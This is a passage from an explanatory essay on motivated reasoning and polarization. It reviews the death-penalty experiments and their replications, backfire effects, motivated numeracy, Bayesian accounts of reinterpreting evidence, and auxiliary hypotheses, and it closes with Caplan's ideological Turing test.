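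Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent opinions on the death penalty, 24 in favor and 24 against. The researchers invented two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it does not, and had each student read about both. One study compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain how the students rated the studies.

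The students considered the studies one at a time. They first read a card that gave only the result and reported how much it had changed their views. Then they read about the method, criticisms of it, and replies to those criticisms. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in a short essay, and again reported how much their views had changed. All the scales ran from -8 to 8.

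The table gives the average answers and those from Guess and Coppock's replication. In the last two rows, a positive number means people reported moving toward supporting the death penalty, or toward believing that it deters murder.

| | Supporters, original | Opponents, original | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | -2.1 | 4.0 | -0.6 |
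| Quality of the study that found none | -1.6 | -0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | -2.1 | 4.0 | -1.5 |
| How convincing: study that found none | -1.8 | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in view of the death penalty | 1.5 | -1.7 | 2.6 | -3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | 1.4 | -1.8 | 2.8 | -3.5 |

In the original experiment, each camp thought the study supporting its side was better conducted and more convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same evidence had pushed the two camps further apart, which is called belief polarization.

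The students' answers were quite different when they had seen only the result cards and had not yet read any details. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points toward the death penalty after the result that favored it and 0.7 points away after the result that didn't. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points toward it and 0.9 points away. Both groups moved in the direction of each result, but they moved further when they liked it. That difference is enough to produce polarization even if nobody rejects any evidence outright.

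The students resisted unwelcome evidence outright only after they had read the details and criticisms. Supporters of the death penalty then said the study that found no deterrence had moved them 0.7 points further in favor of it. Kunda takes the contrast as support for her view that people accept unwelcome evidence when they can't refute it. But the researchers had supplied the objections, so the experiment couldn't show whether the students would have thought of them unaided.

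### What happened with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock ran their version online in 2014, with updated dates and graphs. They recruited people with consistent views on the death penalty and randomly assigned them to read one of six pairs of reports. The pairs were two reports in favor of deterrence, two against, one of each, two inconclusive, one inconclusive and one in favor, and one inconclusive and one against. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the published number of participants to 686.

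The 118 people who read one report on each side went through the same procedure as the Stanford students. As the table shows, each camp again preferred the study on its own side and reported moving further toward its own position. The reported changes were about twice as large as in 1979, possibly because people answered with online sliders instead of on paper. On its own, this part of the experiment would seem to confirm what Lord and colleagues concluded.

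Results from the other groups changed the conclusion. Guess and Coppock asked everyone for their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after the experiment, and compared people who had read different pairs of reports. Those who read two reports in favor of deterrence believed in it more afterward than those who read two against it, by about one point among both supporters and opponents. Opinions of the death penalty itself differed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, and the second figure could easily be due to chance.

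The closest test of the 1979 question compares people who read one report on each side with people who read two inconclusive reports. If mixed evidence polarized people, it should have raised supporters' belief in deterrence and lowered opponents'. Guess and Coppock estimate that it raised both by about 0.3 points, although only the opponents' change was statistically significant.

If anything, both camps also responded more to reports against their own side than to reports they liked. Each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by an estimated 0.36 points, while each report in favor raised it by 0.12. Among opponents, a favorable report raised the belief by 0.31 points and an unfavorable one lowered it by 0.20. The difference may only mean that people near one end of a scale have more room to move toward the other.

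Two features of the original design misled Lord and colleagues. The more serious was the lack of a control group. All 48 students read mixed evidence, so the researchers could compare only supporters with opponents, who differed from the start. They needed to compare supporters who read the evidence with similar supporters who read something else. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the students' views hardened because of the evidence or for another reason, such as having just written essays defending their opinions.

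The other problem is that students had to estimate how much their own minds had changed. A student who still firmly opposed the death penalty might choose a negative number just to express that opposition. Several other researchers repeated the experiment but calculated the change from opinions measured before and after it. Guess and Coppock report that none of them found polarization this way. For example, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found biased ratings of essays on two controversial issues, but found polarization on the death penalty only in the changes that people reported.

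When Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, they reached the same conclusion whichever measure they used. Self-reports can mislead in the other analysis, probably because a supporter who says "I moved three points in favor" is partly restating a firm opinion and partly responding to the evidence. Supporters restate their opinions in every group, so comparing groups removes that part and leaves the effect of the evidence.

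The same person can therefore rate evidence in a biased way and still update on it honestly. Someone may think an opponent's study is poor but give it a little weight anyway. This matters in disputes between frameworks, because people usually hear what their opponents think of a piece of evidence but cannot see the small change in their opponents' beliefs.

### Where the backfire effect now stands

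A backfire effect occurs when evidence or a correction makes people believe more firmly in the claim it contradicts. Guess and Coppock trace the idea to Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who in 1944 noticed that election messages had produced a few "boomerangs" among voters who resented them. The effect became widely known after a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Reifler, in which some people who read a correction of a false claim about weapons in Iraq came to believe the claim more. Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of that experiment on a range of issues and found a backfire effect in only one.

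Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments in conditions that favored the effect. One began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when Americans were arguing bitterly about guns. In a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people, some read nothing, some read an invented study linking strict gun laws to fewer gun deaths and injuries, and some read one linking them to more. Support for stricter laws was 69% among people who read nothing, 72% among those who read the favorable study, and 62% among those who read the unfavorable one. In the other experiment, people watched videos about the minimum wage and moved toward the view in the video. Some of the change remained at least ten days later.

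Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects of information on supporters or opponents of a policy, and 23 went in the direction of the information. Eleven were statistically significant, so many of the effects were small or uncertain. An average can also hide a minority who moved the other way. They looked for such people by political party, strength of opinion and several other traits, and found no convincing sign of them. They also reasoned that if some people had moved against the evidence, opinions would have been more spread out among those who read it, but opinions mostly were not.

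In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) extends the argument to many more randomized experiments. He finds that opposing groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same small amount, so the gap between them barely changes. He suggests that the gap comes mostly from other things, such as what party leaders endorse and which arguments people happen to hear.

Backfire effects sometimes occur. Correcting false beliefs about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less likely to intend to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found this again in a second study. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996) concluded that mixed evidence does move people from a moderate position to an extreme one, but infrequently. Some of what earlier researchers had counted as polarization was people with no settled opinion forming a moderate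 one.

These experiments may also make people seem slightly more open to evidence than they are, because participants had to read evidence they might otherwise have avoided. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people generally prefer information that agrees with them, though they sometimes seek out opposing information to monitor the other side. Guess and Coppock also suspect that people might shift their views against the evidence when the opponent presenting it insults them, which did not happen in their experiments. But the belief that evidence will only make opponents more stubborn has little support, so it is a weak reason to withhold evidence from them.

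### Do people want it, or expect it?

People's preference for studies that support their views is much better established than the backfire effect. Psychologists usually take this preference as evidence of motivated reasoning, but people mostly want their existing beliefs to be true, so it is hard to separate the influence of desire from that of prior belief. A supporter of the death penalty may doubt a study that found no deterrence because the result is unpleasant, or because it conflicts with everything else they have read. By Bayes' rule, someone with good grounds for their view may even be right to doubt the study.

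Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt by Celniker and Ditto (2024) to separate the effects of prior beliefs and wishes. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked (their prior belief) and whether they supported it (a stand-in for their wish). They then rated the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its result. Both the belief and the wish contributed to biased ratings. The separation is imperfect, since someone may say a policy works only because they support it. Still, this finding and Kunda's caffeine study make it hard to attribute the bias entirely to prior beliefs.

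Where the bias enters remains an open question. Some psychologists argue that people's wishes affect only what they read and how they interpret it, and that people cannot choose how far a piece of evidence changes their minds once they have evaluated it. If so, telling people to update more fairly would do little good, and they would need to change how they read.

### Does ability protect people?

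Kunda's account suggests that people who are good with numbers may be more prone to biased reasoning, because a clever person can construct a plausible justification for almost anything. If biased reasoning were just carelessness, they should be less prone to it. Kahan and colleagues tested these predictions in spring 2013 on 1,111 American adults, using a problem that most people get wrong.

The problem asks people to read a table of four numbers. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example about gun control:

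| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of the 128 cities without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. Most people conclude instead that gun control increases crime, because they compare 223 with the smaller numbers beside it (75) or below it (107) in the table. They don't account for there being far more cities with gun control than without it.

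Kahan and colleagues told some participants that such a table showed the results of a trial of a skin rash cream, and told others that the same numbers showed the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They switched the column headings for half of each group, which reversed the correct answer. Participants had earlier taken a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to use quantitative information.

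More numerate people did much better on the skin cream question. Liberals and conservatives gave different answers on the handgun ban, and the difference was largest among the most numerate, who seemed to work through the numbers only when they disliked the obvious answer. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively to reach the answer that suits their group, which they call motivated numeracy.

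Other researchers soon tried to repeat this striking result. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures is *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), in which 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans answered correctly about equally often in every case. This is also a problem for identity-protective cognition, since few topics at the time seem to have been better signs of party loyalty.

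Kahan and Ellen Peters, his co-author on the original experiment, replied that the failures might be due to small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a large probability sample, chosen at random from the population, and checked with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. In January 2022, 2,355 Americans each read a table on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. The tables used the same four numbers as Kahan's.

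Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was still about 8 points after the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy. More numerate people made fewer mistakes, but numeracy helped just as much when the correct answer went against their side as when it favored them. Politics therefore affected their answers about as much as it affected everyone else's.

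On gun control, the issue Kahan had used, the pattern was if anything the reverse of his. Politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That contrast could be due to chance, because only about 470 people read each table, probably fewer than read the gun table in Kahan's experiment. The result across all five issues is more reliable and is strong evidence against motivated numeracy as a general rule.

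Kahan's experiment was meant to explain something that surveys do show. According to *Pro-Science Beliefs* (2025), American liberals and conservatives disagree most about climate change, evolution and stem cell research among those most inclined to reflect. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook has argued that politically motivated reasoning may not be directly responsible. Reflective people may, for example, rely more on what they already believe. Stagnaro and colleagues also looked for this in how people read the tables and found no sign of it. Another possible explanation is that reflective people read more about these subjects in sources their side trusts, and come away with firmer opinions.

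Recent reviews disagree about how much ability affects motivated reasoning. *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025) cites research in which the most politically sophisticated citizens are especially prone to it. Hutmacher and colleagues found studies for and against this, and others in which traits such as enjoyment of thinking made no difference. They report better evidence for reducing bias by changing the situation than by relying on clever people. Bias decreases somewhat when researchers pay participants for correct answers or tell them how biased their earlier answers were.

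One reason for the disagreement is that most experiments measure the average bias of a group and can't measure any one person's bias. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) developed a scale for individuals in Germany. Participants judge whether factual claims are true or false. For half of the scale, the correct answers suit the left, such as "true" for the claim that the Arctic had about a third more summer ice in 1980 than it has today. For the other half, they suit the right, such as "false" for the claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year.

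For each half, Stolp and colleagues calculate how well a person tells true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true claims the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share to a standard scale on which 50% is zero. Someone who accepts 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones has a d′ of about 1.7, and someone who guesses has one of about zero. A person who scores much higher on one half of the scale than on the other is biased toward that side.

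In samples of 446 and 1,359 people, Stolp and colleagues found that this bias was distinct from education and political knowledge. Bias about climate and energy correlated moderately with bias about migration and crime. One weakness of the scale is that a person who reads only left-leaning newspapers may have learned more of the facts that suit the left, and would then score as biased even if they evaluated every claim fairly.

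## When is it reasonable to reinterpret evidence in the light of a framework?

People with good grounds for a belief have some reason to doubt a source that denies it, whether or not they care about the answer. Bayes' rule can show how much doubt is reasonable and when it becomes a mistake.

### Two readers and one report

Suppose two people disagree about whether a new drug works. The believer thinks it is 90% likely to work, and the doubter thinks it is 10% likely. Neither has a preference about which answer is right. They then read on an unfamiliar website that the drug does not work. Both think the website is 50% likely to be reliable. A reliable website is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one gives random answers.

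The table shows what each of them should expect in 1,000 cases like this one. For each combination, it gives the number of cases in which the website reports that the drug does not work.

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Drug works, website reliable | 45 of 450 | 5 of 50 |
| Drug works, website unreliable | 225 of 450 | 25 of 50 |
| Drug does not work, website reliable | 45 of 50 | 405 of 450 |
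| Drug does not work, website unreliable | 25 of 50 | 225 of 450 |
| All cases with this report | 340 | 660 |

After reading the report, the believer needs to consider only the 340 cases in which it appears. The drug works in 270 of them, so the believer's confidence in the drug falls from 90% to about 79%. The website is reliable in 90 of them, so the believer's trust in it falls from 50% to about 26%. For the doubter, the drug works in 30 of the 660 cases and the website is reliable in 410, so confidence in the drug falls from 10% to about 5% and trust in the website rises to about 62%.

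Both people have moved toward the report's claim, and the gap between them has narrowed slightly. But if a psychologist asked them to rate the website, their answers would look just like biased assimilation. Their ratings differ because a source that contradicts a very likely claim is probably mistaken, and unreliable sources make more mistakes than reliable ones.

Real people sometimes show the same pattern. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, asked 124 students for their opinions on six issues, such as animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then read six arguments for a position on one issue, six against a position on another, and three of each on a third. The more strongly students supported a position, the higher they rated the arguments for it and the lower they rated the arguments against it. Yet on average their opinions moved toward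 the position after favorable arguments, away from it after unfavorable ones, and hardly at all after a mix of both.

This does not prove that the students were reasoning as Bayes' rule requires. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, point out that researchers who are free to choose people's priors and likelihoods can make almost any set of answers fit the rule. They conclude that biased ratings are poor evidence of whether people follow it. Researchers could learn more from ratings if they also measured how confident people were in their beliefs beforehand.

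### Counting a belief twice

Lord, Ross and Lepper did not blame their students for thinking more highly of studies that agreed with them, so long as the students already had good grounds for their opinions. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), thinks this is too permissive if it means people may give unwelcome evidence less weight just because they already disagree with it.

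The believer is right to trust the website less after its report. The mistake would be to then think, "This is a poor source, so its report hardly counts," and work out the effect of the report again, starting from 90% confidence in the drug and only 26% trust in the website. The believer would end up at about 85% instead of 79%. If the doubter did the same with 62% trust, the doubter would end up at just under 4% instead of just under 5%. The gap between them would grow from 80 percentage points to 82, when it should shrink to 75, because each would have counted the same prior belief twice, once as the starting point and once as a reason to adjust the weight of the report.

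They can still use their new opinion of the website when it reports on something unrelated, but it is a mistake to apply that opinion to the report they based it on.

Kelly objects that double counting makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose someone begins at 50% and reads two independent websites of the kind described above, one reporting that the drug works and the other that it does not. The reports cancel out, so this person should end at 50% whichever they read first. Someone who double counts ends at about 54% after reading the favorable report first and about 46% after reading the unfavorable one first. In Kelly's version, a person consults the expert with the nearer office first, then an equally reliable expert who disagrees, and ends up agreeing with the first.

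The extreme form of this mistake comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If I am justified in believing that the drug works, then I seem justified in believing that any evidence against it is misleading. Since it is sensible to ignore misleading evidence, it seems I should ignore all evidence against the drug. Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's answer that once the contrary evidence arrives, I may no longer be justified in believing that the drug works, and then I have lost my reason for calling the evidence misleading.

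Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Kahan, in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, describes what happens in the long run when people derive that weight from their existing beliefs. Someone who does so entirely will never change their mind, and someone who does so partly will approach the truth more slowly than they should. The two readers avoided this because, despite disagreeing about the drug, both thought the report had a 30% chance of appearing if the drug works and a 70% chance if it does not.

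### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Kelly thinks most people treat unwelcome evidence more respectably than Kripke's dogmatist, who ignores it. They think harder about it than about evidence they like, and this can push people's views further apart even if none of them makes a mistake in reasoning.

He illustrates this with Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues. Imagine that Cebes is sure people do not have immortal souls, and Socrates gives him an argument that they do. It would be dogmatic for Cebes to reply that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false. Suppose instead that his suspicion leads him to study the argument closely until he notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Cebes would have missed this if he had liked the conclusion. But he now rejects the argument because of the flaw, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in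 immortality had found it.

People also look harder for alternative explanations of facts they dislike. Suppose that a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than the state next door. Someone who thinks the death penalty deters murder will probably accept deterrence as the explanation and look no further. Someone who doubts it will look for another explanation and may find a good one, such as a difference in age between the two populations. The doubter should then give the comparison less weight, because how strongly a fact supports one explanation depends on which others a person knows about. Kelly's historical example is the apparent design of living things, which became weaker evidence for a creator once Darwin offered another explanation.

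This seems to break Kelly's own rule about order, since the evidence people see first determines which later evidence they examine more closely. Kelly answers by distinguishing the data people have read from everything that bears on what they should believe, which includes the explanations they have thought of. Two people who have read the same studies in a different order have the same data, but if one has thought of more explanations for some of it, they may reasonably reach different conclusions.

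Kelly is reluctant to condemn people for examining one side's evidence more closely than the other's, because scientists do the same. They spend much more effort on observations that their theory fails to explain than on looking for new explanations of what it already explains well. But he thinks that people who know they do this should be less confident in their long-held beliefs, which have probably benefited from the uneven scrutiny. He compares them to someone who hears about a man called Leopold from a single source that passes on only the bad things. This person may reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn how the source selects what to pass on.

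Kelly does not say how much less confident people should be, and it's hard to see how he could. He also took it as established that mixed evidence pushes opposing camps apart. Some later experiments contradict this and suggest that uneven scrutiny has little effect in a single sitting. But Kelly worries more about beliefs people have held since childhood, and short experiments cannot settle whether he is right about those.

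### Can the same evidence drive rational people apart?

In the drug example, both readers moved the same way because they agreed about how reliable the website was. Suppose instead that the believer suspects a rival drug company runs the website and thinks it is right only 30% of the time, while the doubter thinks it is right 70% of the time. When the website reports that the drug does not work, the believer's confidence that it works rises from 90% to about 95%, and the doubter's falls from 10% to about 5%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, even though they moved in opposite directions.

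Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe how a voter who thinks a party leader is well informed but has opposite interests can reasonably do the reverse of what the leader advises. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that rational people's beliefs can also diverge if they disagree about the likely causes of what they observe.

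*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) argues that such models explain less than they seem to, because the people in them could not have predicted which way they would move. If the website had reported that the drug works, the believer would have fallen to about 79% and the doubter would have risen to about 21%, bringing them much closer together. Before reading it, neither could expect the website to move them in a particular direction on average. The officers who searched Dreyfus's apartment ignored this same constraint.

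But people can often predict how their opinions will change. Dorst knew that reading Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that reading Thomas Piketty would make him less so. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He had no view on whether philosophers can separate truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on facts. Most Oxford students accepted this distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so Cohen could predict which view he would adopt at each. A predictable change like this is irrational by the usual Bayesian standard.

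Dorst thinks it can be rational to reinterpret evidence in the light of a framework when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether letters can fill the gaps in a string such as P_A_ET to make an English word (in this case, PLANET). A fair coin toss determined whether her string has a solution. If she finds a word, she knows she should be certain there is one, but if she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed something obvious.

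In Dorst's simplest model, Haley finds the word in half of the cases where there is one. What she should believe depends on which of these things happens:

- A quarter of the time she finds the word, and should be 100% confident that there is one.
- A quarter of the time there is a word but she misses it. The string looks like a word, so she should rise to 67%, though she can't be sure that this is the right response.
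- Half of the time there is no word, and she should fall to 33%.

Haley's confidence starts at 50% and ends at about 58% on average. So she can expect to become more confident, even though each response brings her closer to the truth. If she does this with many strings, she can predict that she will become too confident about how many have solutions.

Arguments may work in a similar way. A person who finds a flaw in an argument knows how to judge it, but one who finds none may wonder whether they missed one. If people find flaws more easily in their opponents' arguments, they will drift toward their own side, even though each step seems likely to make them more accurate. Kelly thinks people who know about the drift should correct for it. On Dorst's account, they could foresee it and still have good reason to take every step.

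The standard Bayesian objection is that failing to find a word is information. Haley knows that she found nothing, so she should answer 33% whether or not there was a word to find. Her average is then exactly 50%, and the drift disappears. Dorst replies that his version is more accurate, because it gives the same answers except when Haley misses a real word, and then it comes closer to the truth. This reply depends on his assumption that her hunches about such strings are good. If they were no better than chance, she would be more accurate staying at 33%.

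The dispute is about whether a response can be rational even if the person cannot confirm that it was. The philosopher Bernhard Salow uses the same connection Dorst relies on to argue for the opposite conclusion, that people can always be certain what their evidence supports. Dorst has shown that predictable polarization can be rational given his assumptions. But a word puzzle can't show whether people who drift toward their friends' opinions actually have good hunches, which is a question for psychologists.

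### How to tell a wish from distrust

Druckman and McGrath point out that two people may reject the same report on climate change for different reasons, yet their answers to a survey may look identical. Someone who doubts that people are warming the planet may dismiss the report because they want to go on doubting. Someone else may sincerely want the right answer but have little trust in climate scientists. They end up with the same belief, and usually they started with the same one too.

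Some researchers found that from 2010 to 2014 Democrats came to support more action on climate change while Republicans came to support less, and called this strong evidence of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath respond that Democrats and Republicans may instead have heard different things from politicians they trusted. They argue that most studies of climate opinion can't detect motivated reasoning, not that it is rare. A more trusted messenger may be enough to persuade people who doubt climate change because they distrust scientists, but people who want to go on doubting would first need a different motive.

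Kahan's solution is to show everyone the same evidence and change only what it seems to imply for their political side. If their opinion of its quality then changes, he infers that loyalty is the cause. This is much better than comparing people who read different things, but it may not entirely remove the influence of prior beliefs. People who see a film of a protest may judge the protesters differently after learning their cause because they expect its supporters to behave badly, not because they want them to.

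The economist Michael Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to remove prior beliefs from the comparison. His participants answered factual questions with numerical answers, such as how many murders and manslaughters there were per million Americans in 2016, given that there were 54 in 2008. He asked each person for their median, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants had to estimate the chance that their message came from True News, and could earn more for accurate estimates.

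A person who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing about the source from such a message. Let T and F stand for True News and Fake News, and G for a message that the answer is greater than the person's guess. True News sends G only if the answer really is greater, and the person has just said that the chance of this is one half. Fake News sends G only if the answer is less, and the chance of this is also one half. So P(G | T) and P(G | F) are both 1/2, and Bayes' rule gives

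P(T | G) = (P(T) × 1/2) / (P(T) × 1/2 + P(F) × 1/2) = P(T)

The last step works because P(T) and P(F) add up to 1. The same calculation applies to a message that the answer is less than the guess. The result is the same whether the person guessed 20 or 200, because they always think the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess. The believer and the doubter had reason to rate their website differently because its report was much more surprising to one than to the other. In Thaler's experiment, both messages are equally surprising to everyone, so differences in trust must have another cause.

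Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analyzed the answers of 897 Americans who preferred one of the two main parties. The nine political topics included crime under Obama, climate change, refugees and gun laws. On average, people thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, people's trust in the messages fell between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

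People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. This happened because their guesses were often wrong in the direction their party would like, so true messages tended to correct them and false ones tended to push them further the same way.

The design relies on people reporting their medians honestly and correctly. Many probably don't quite understand what a median is, but Thaler got similar results from the third of participants whose guess lay exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. People probably weren't just cheering for their party either. If they had been, their first guess would already have favored it, and they would have had no reason to move further in that direction afterward, as many did. Another possibility, which is harder to rule out, is that people gave a hasty first guess and then remembered reasons for a more partisan answer.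 Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about messages they liked, which is slight evidence against this.

So a wish can affect how much people trust a source even when Bayes' rule gives them no reason to change their minds. But real news seldom comes as a message that the truth is above or below the reader's own guess. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) designed a test with more realistic information, based on the principle Kelly used, that the order of the evidence should make no difference.

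In the first experiment, people read about American ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading reasons for or against them. An endorsement did not matter more when it came first, as it should have if party loyalty affected how people read the reasons. Endorsements did have a large effect, more than twice that of a favorable reason, but people who trust their party's judgment could rationally respond that way.

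In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, the proposal's assigned advocates were about 7% more likely than its assigned critics to say it would get their vote. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Being assigned a side by chance was enough to put people in something like soldier mindset while they read.

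Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may do more to cause motivated reasoning than belonging to a party. This is hard to reconcile with Thaler's results, in which party clearly mattered. Wishes may have more influence when the information gives people no other basis for judgment, as in Thaler's experiment. People may also have cared less about the ballot proposals, all of which had supporters and opponents in both parties.

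### What to blame when a prediction fails

A framework's central claims rarely predict anything on their own, which gives people another way to deal with unwelcome evidence. Suppose Bill turns his dial up high and finds that the house warms no faster than usual. He could give up the valve theory, or he could decide that someone has left a window open, because his prediction relied on both the valve theory and the auxiliary assumption that the windows were shut.

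The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem thought every experiment in physics was like this. A physicist tests a group of hypotheses together, and when the prediction fails, learns only that at least one of them is wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world, and held that people have a lot of freedom in choosing which to revise.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that Bayes' rule limits this freedom. Let h be the central claim, a the auxiliary assumption and d the failed prediction. In the simplest case, the failure rules out only the possibility that both h and a are true, and the other possibilities explain it equally well. Then

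P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a | h))

Suppose Bill is 90% confident in the valve theory and, independently, 50% confident that the windows are shut. Both are true in 45 of 100 such cases, and the failure rules those out. Of the remaining 55, the valve theory is true in 45 and the windows are shut in 5. So his confidence in the theory should fall to about 82%, and his confidence that the windows are shut to about 9%. But if he had checked the windows and was 95% sure they were shut, his confidence in the theory should fall to about 31%. In both cases, his confidence should fall more in the assumption that had less support beforehand, and he can reason this way without wanting to protect the theory.

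Astronomers faced this choice when the orbit of Uranus differed slightly from what Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They had excellent evidence for the theory and much less for the assumption that they had found all the planets. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unknown planet would account for the irregularities. The following year, astronomers saw that planet, Neptune, through a telescope.

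Le Verrier tried the same idea on Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. He proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without one, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

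Lakatos divided a framework into a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that its holders may change to defend it. He considered such changes a normal part of science and judged them by whether they led to new predictions, some of which turned out to be true. Neptune passes this test because Le Verrier and Adams predicted something outside the original problem that anyone with a good telescope could look for. Vulcan was also reasonable to propose because it led to a new prediction, but that prediction failed.

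Physicists had a less promising defense of the ether, a substance they thought carried light through space. When Michelson and Morley's experiment failed to detect it, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the result. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment."

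The same test applies outside physics. Picquart's superiors said a second spy must have learned to imitate Dreyfus's handwriting. If Esterhazy had done this, letters he wrote before he had any reason to imitate Dreyfus should have been in different handwriting. Someone who seriously believed the explanation could have tested it by asking to see some of those letters.

Lakatos's test is difficult to apply during a dispute, because a new prediction may take years to check. The Bayesian calculation gives a rough idea of how long someone can keep blaming auxiliary assumptions. Each time Bill blames a different assumption that he had thought 50% likely, the odds of the valve theory should halve. One such failure lowers his confidence in the theory from 90% to 82%, and four lower it to 36%. Each excuse may be reasonable on its own even though the whole series is not, and a person who judges every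 failure separately, starting from 90% each time, will never notice.

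## How can we test whether someone understands a view they reject?

Anyone who accuses a rival of making too many excuses is claiming to know what the rival assumed beforehand, and how confidently. Most people who argue about politics or religion would say they know such things about the other side. Saying so is weak evidence that they do, so a few bloggers and psychologists have looked for ways to check.

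### Asking people how open-minded they are

Psychologists usually measure open-mindedness with questionnaires. On the widely used Actively Open-minded Thinking scale, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." People with high scores tend to be better at judging an argument regardless of whether they like its conclusion, and less drawn to conspiracy theories.

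*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) explains why such scales are still weak evidence. People may give the answers they think the researcher wants, or the ones that make them look good, and hardly anyone wants to call themselves closed-minded. This subject adds another problem, because people who cannot see past their own point of view are poorly equipped to notice that they can't. Someone with a strong soldier mindset may therefore sincerely give the answers expected of a scout.

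The scale also may not measure a single trait. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman analyzed answers from 3,345 people and found four dimensions, some about knowledge and others about tolerance of people. Janssen and colleagues (2020) concluded that no selection of items from a 41-item version could validly rank people by how open-mindedly they think. Newer scales of intellectual humility, which cover whether people recognize that they might be wrong, also rely on self-report.

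Even an accurate scale would measure a general attitude, not understanding of a particular view. A person can be willing to hear both sides of every question and still not know why anyone is a vegan.

### Caplan's bet

The economist Paul Krugman once told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian, thought this was wrong about people with doctorates in the social sciences. Writing on the economics site Econlib (2011), he proposed a way to find out, based on Alan Turing's test for computers. A machine passes Turing's test if a human judge who converses with it and with a person cannot reliably tell which is which.

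In Caplan's version, he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would, but Krugman did not accept.

He called this an ideological Turing test and added that a fair comparison needs people of the same kind, such as two economists rather than an economist and a radio host.

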